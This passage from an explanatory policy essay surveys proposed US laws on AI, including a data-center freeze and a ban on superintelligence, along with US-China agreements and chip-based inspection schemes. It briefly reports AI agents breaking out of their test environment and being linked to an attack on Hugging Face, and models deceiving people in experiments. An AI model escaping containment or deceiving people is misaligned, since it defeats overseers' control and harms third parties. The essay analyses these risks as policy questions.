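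The freeze would end only when Congress passed laws meeting certain conditions and expressly lifted it. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses from AI, and share the industry's wealth. They would also have to ensure that new data centers created union jobs and did not raise anyone's electricity bill or worsen climate change. These are the wrong conditions for ending a safety measure, because the freeze would continue even if researchers proved that superintelligence was safe, or if Congress passed an excellent safety law that ignored electricity bills. A later Congress could still repeal the freeze.

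A company could move computing power in its existing data centers from customers to research, so users might notice a shortage long before researchers did. The freeze would probably slow AI eventually, because training and running larger models take more chips, but it would do little in the 6 to 12 months that worry Amodei most.

### Banning superintelligence

Sanders's second bill addresses the risk of extinction much more directly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department was running and had issued safety rules. The department would monitor frontier systems, make developers remove dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. People who broke the law could get up to 20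 years in prison, and the government could force companies that broke it to dissolve (the "corporate death penalty").

After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs.

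The pause could be long. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau didn't open for a year and didn't issue its main mortgage rule until January 2013. A similar delay would give Chinese companies about two and a half years to close an eight-month gap. But a president who disliked the pause could appoint a friendly secretary, who could end it within weeks by publishing weak rules. This is probably the easiest way to defeat the bill. Congress could prevent it by writing minimum safety standards into the law, as Kornbluh suggests.

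The harshest penalty, dissolving the company, might also go unused. American prosecutors became warier of charging large companies after the criminal case against Arthur Andersen helped destroy the firm in 2002 and thousands of innocent employees lost their jobs. A government that depended on an AI company for its cyberdefenses would be even more reluctant to dissolve it. Large fines and prison terms for the executives responsible would be more credible threats.

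*Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech on 1 December and said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He said that November's technology outages might be the beginning of catastrophic breakdowns, although the administration had said they were not a coordinated cyberattack. He also said that the government would investigate a toy maker whose products killed children, and that states would close a restaurant that made its customers sick. These comparisons are good arguments for making companies prove that their products are safe, but they don't justify a ban, because toy makers may still design new toys.

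Fortune quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill, including one who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely result of the present course. Giella cites a Politico poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same dangers, praised Sanders and Casar but did not endorse the ban.

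Neither of Sanders's bills is likely to become law soon. If they haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse and he would have to introduce them again. Democrats will then have more power, but Trump wants to leave AI alone, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. The bills may still matter, because a disaster could change many votes quickly, and Congress would probably use whatever text was ready.

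### Can a law define something nobody has built?

Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. News reports at the bill's launch described it as a system that exceeds human ability. The difference matters because frontier models already match skilled people at many tasks in programming, mathematics, hacking and debating. A prosecutor could reasonably call that a broad range, and the department would then have to destroy products that hundreds of millions of people use.

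If judges instead read the definition as covering only AI that is better than people at nearly everything, a developer might not know it had broken the law until it had finished building the system. The other part of the definition covers AI able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. No one can test for that conclusively, because the only certain proof would be an AI actually doing it. American courts can also strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid, and they would look closely at one that threatens 20 years in prison.

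One solution is to ban systems that show warning signs of superintelligence instead. According to Roll Call, the bill also forbids systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Inspectors can test for all three. But models have already deceived people in experiments, and an agent that rewrites its own instructions is arguably modifying its own functions, so the bill needs thresholds to avoid banning many of the AI systems on sale today.

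Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, also favors prohibition. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urges governments to act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". The case for acting now is strong if the next disaster might be irreversible. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan he co-wrote, proposed preventing superintelligence for 20 years through measures including bans on AI that improves other AI and on AI that can break out of its environment. The second ban would already have applied to OpenAI's agents, which broke out of their environment in July.

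Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem and mostly solve it by tracking materials. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors can act long before anyone has built one. The closest equivalent in AI is computing power. But unlike the plutonium needed for a bomb, the computing power needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a fixed threshold would soon let dangerous systems through. Bullock, Arnold and Bernardo, in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, recommend that a law name a capable body to keep updating which models the law covers.

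A ban on superintelligence can stop it from being built only by forbidding something else that people can measure. It would be a mistake to send people to prison over a disputed comparison with human intelligence. Congress could instead make it a crime to start a training run above a published size without a license, or to hide one from inspectors. A developer would know exactly when it was breaking that law. The agency issuing the licenses would still have to judge which applications to refuse, and it would sometimes be wrong.

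### What countries have asked of one another

An American ban could not stop anyone else from building superintelligence, so the Sanders-Casar bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements. France put the subject before the UN Security Council on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill. Amodei told the council that AI could threaten humanity as a whole, and Altman said "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News. Amodei asked governments to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing.

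The Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every country, but the United States and China can each veto them, and the American representative opposed new global controls that same day. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI at the center of the G20 when Britain leads it in 2027. He wants a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, but it works by consensus and can't enforce anything. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, belongs to neither the G20 nor the UN.

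Two days before the council met, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Most of them have no frontier AI company to restrain. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, suggests they could still bar companies that don't meet basic safety requirements from their markets. A small country would have little effect alone, but a company would think hard before giving up the whole European market.

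After Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a channel through which the American and Chinese governments can report AI incidents to each other. In November, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The incident channel doesn't limit either country's AI, but it could prevent a war. If American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, it would look like an attack by the American government, and a quick call might persuade Chinese officials that it wasn't. But officials can report only what they know, and OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Each government may also keep quiet about incidents that would embarrass it.

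### How inspectors could check

Representative Ro Khanna wants an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Inspectors could start with the chips. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of them, and very few companies can make the best ones, so governments could keep a register of who buys them. Chips could also help prove their location. A server at a known location sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometers of the server. A cheat can delay the reply but can't speed it up. The Chip Security Act, one of three bills on chip controls that Amodei supports, aims for location checks of this kind.

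Large data centers are also hard to hide. A site with 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 150 megawatts, including cooling. Satellite images can show the building, the power lines and the heat, but not whether the chips are being used to train a new model, answer customers' queries or forecast the weather.

For that, inspectors would need to get inside. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a small fingerprint of the model they are working on. The developer would later give inspectors a record of its training, and they would repeat small parts of the calculation to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. They wouldn't have to check every chip. If a secret training run used 1% of a country's registered chips and inspectors examined 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be:

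1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If the run used only 0.1% of the chips, the chance would fall to about 26%.

None of this would detect chips that aren't on the register. Smugglers already get American chips into China, and China makes its own. Some data centers belong to armies and spy agencies, which neither country would readily open to the other. As training gets more efficient, a secret project also needs fewer chips. Inspectors would therefore be much better at spotting an enormous training run than at checking how a company uses a model it already has.

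This creates a problem for Amodei's list of possible agreements. He thinks a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest for rival powers to sign, but it would be among the hardest to verify, because a single laboratory with one copy of a model might be enough to break it. More than 100 countries have signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons program after joining it. Amodei's comparison of a speed limit with missile treaties has the same weakness, because American satellites could count Soviet missile silos but can't detect whether a model is helping to design its successor.

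Verification can be imperfect as long as it catches cheating before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. If American companies are eight months ahead and inspectors usually discover violations within three months, a secret Chinese project would still be behind when they found it, and the United States could resume its own work. This margin would shrink if AI research sped up, so an agreement would be easier to enforce now than after another year of recursive self-improvement.

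### Which proposal fits which threat?

None of these proposals would do much about surveillance, political persuasion or the loss of jobs that existing models can already do. The data-center bill mentions workers and civil rights, but only as subjects for laws that Congress would still have to write. Limits on how governments and companies use AI would do more to address threats to democracy.

| Proposal | Threat it mainly addresses | Likeliest way around it |
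|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Criminals and terrorists using new models | Using a dangerous model inside the company |
| Embedded evaluators | Loss of control during development, and hidden loyalties | Withholding or redacting what evaluators find |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Recursive self-improvement | Many small improvements, or relabeled research |
| OpenAI's capability limits | AI too far beyond people to control, even if it is obedient | More reinforcement learning |
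| Data-center moratorium | Local costs, and in time the overall pace of AI | Moving existing computing power to research |
| Ban on superintelligence | Extinction and permanent loss of control | Weak rules from a friendly department, or work abroad |
| US-China incident channel | Mistaking an AI accident for an attack | Silence |
| Treaty with inspections | A race between countries | Unregistered chips and secret sites |
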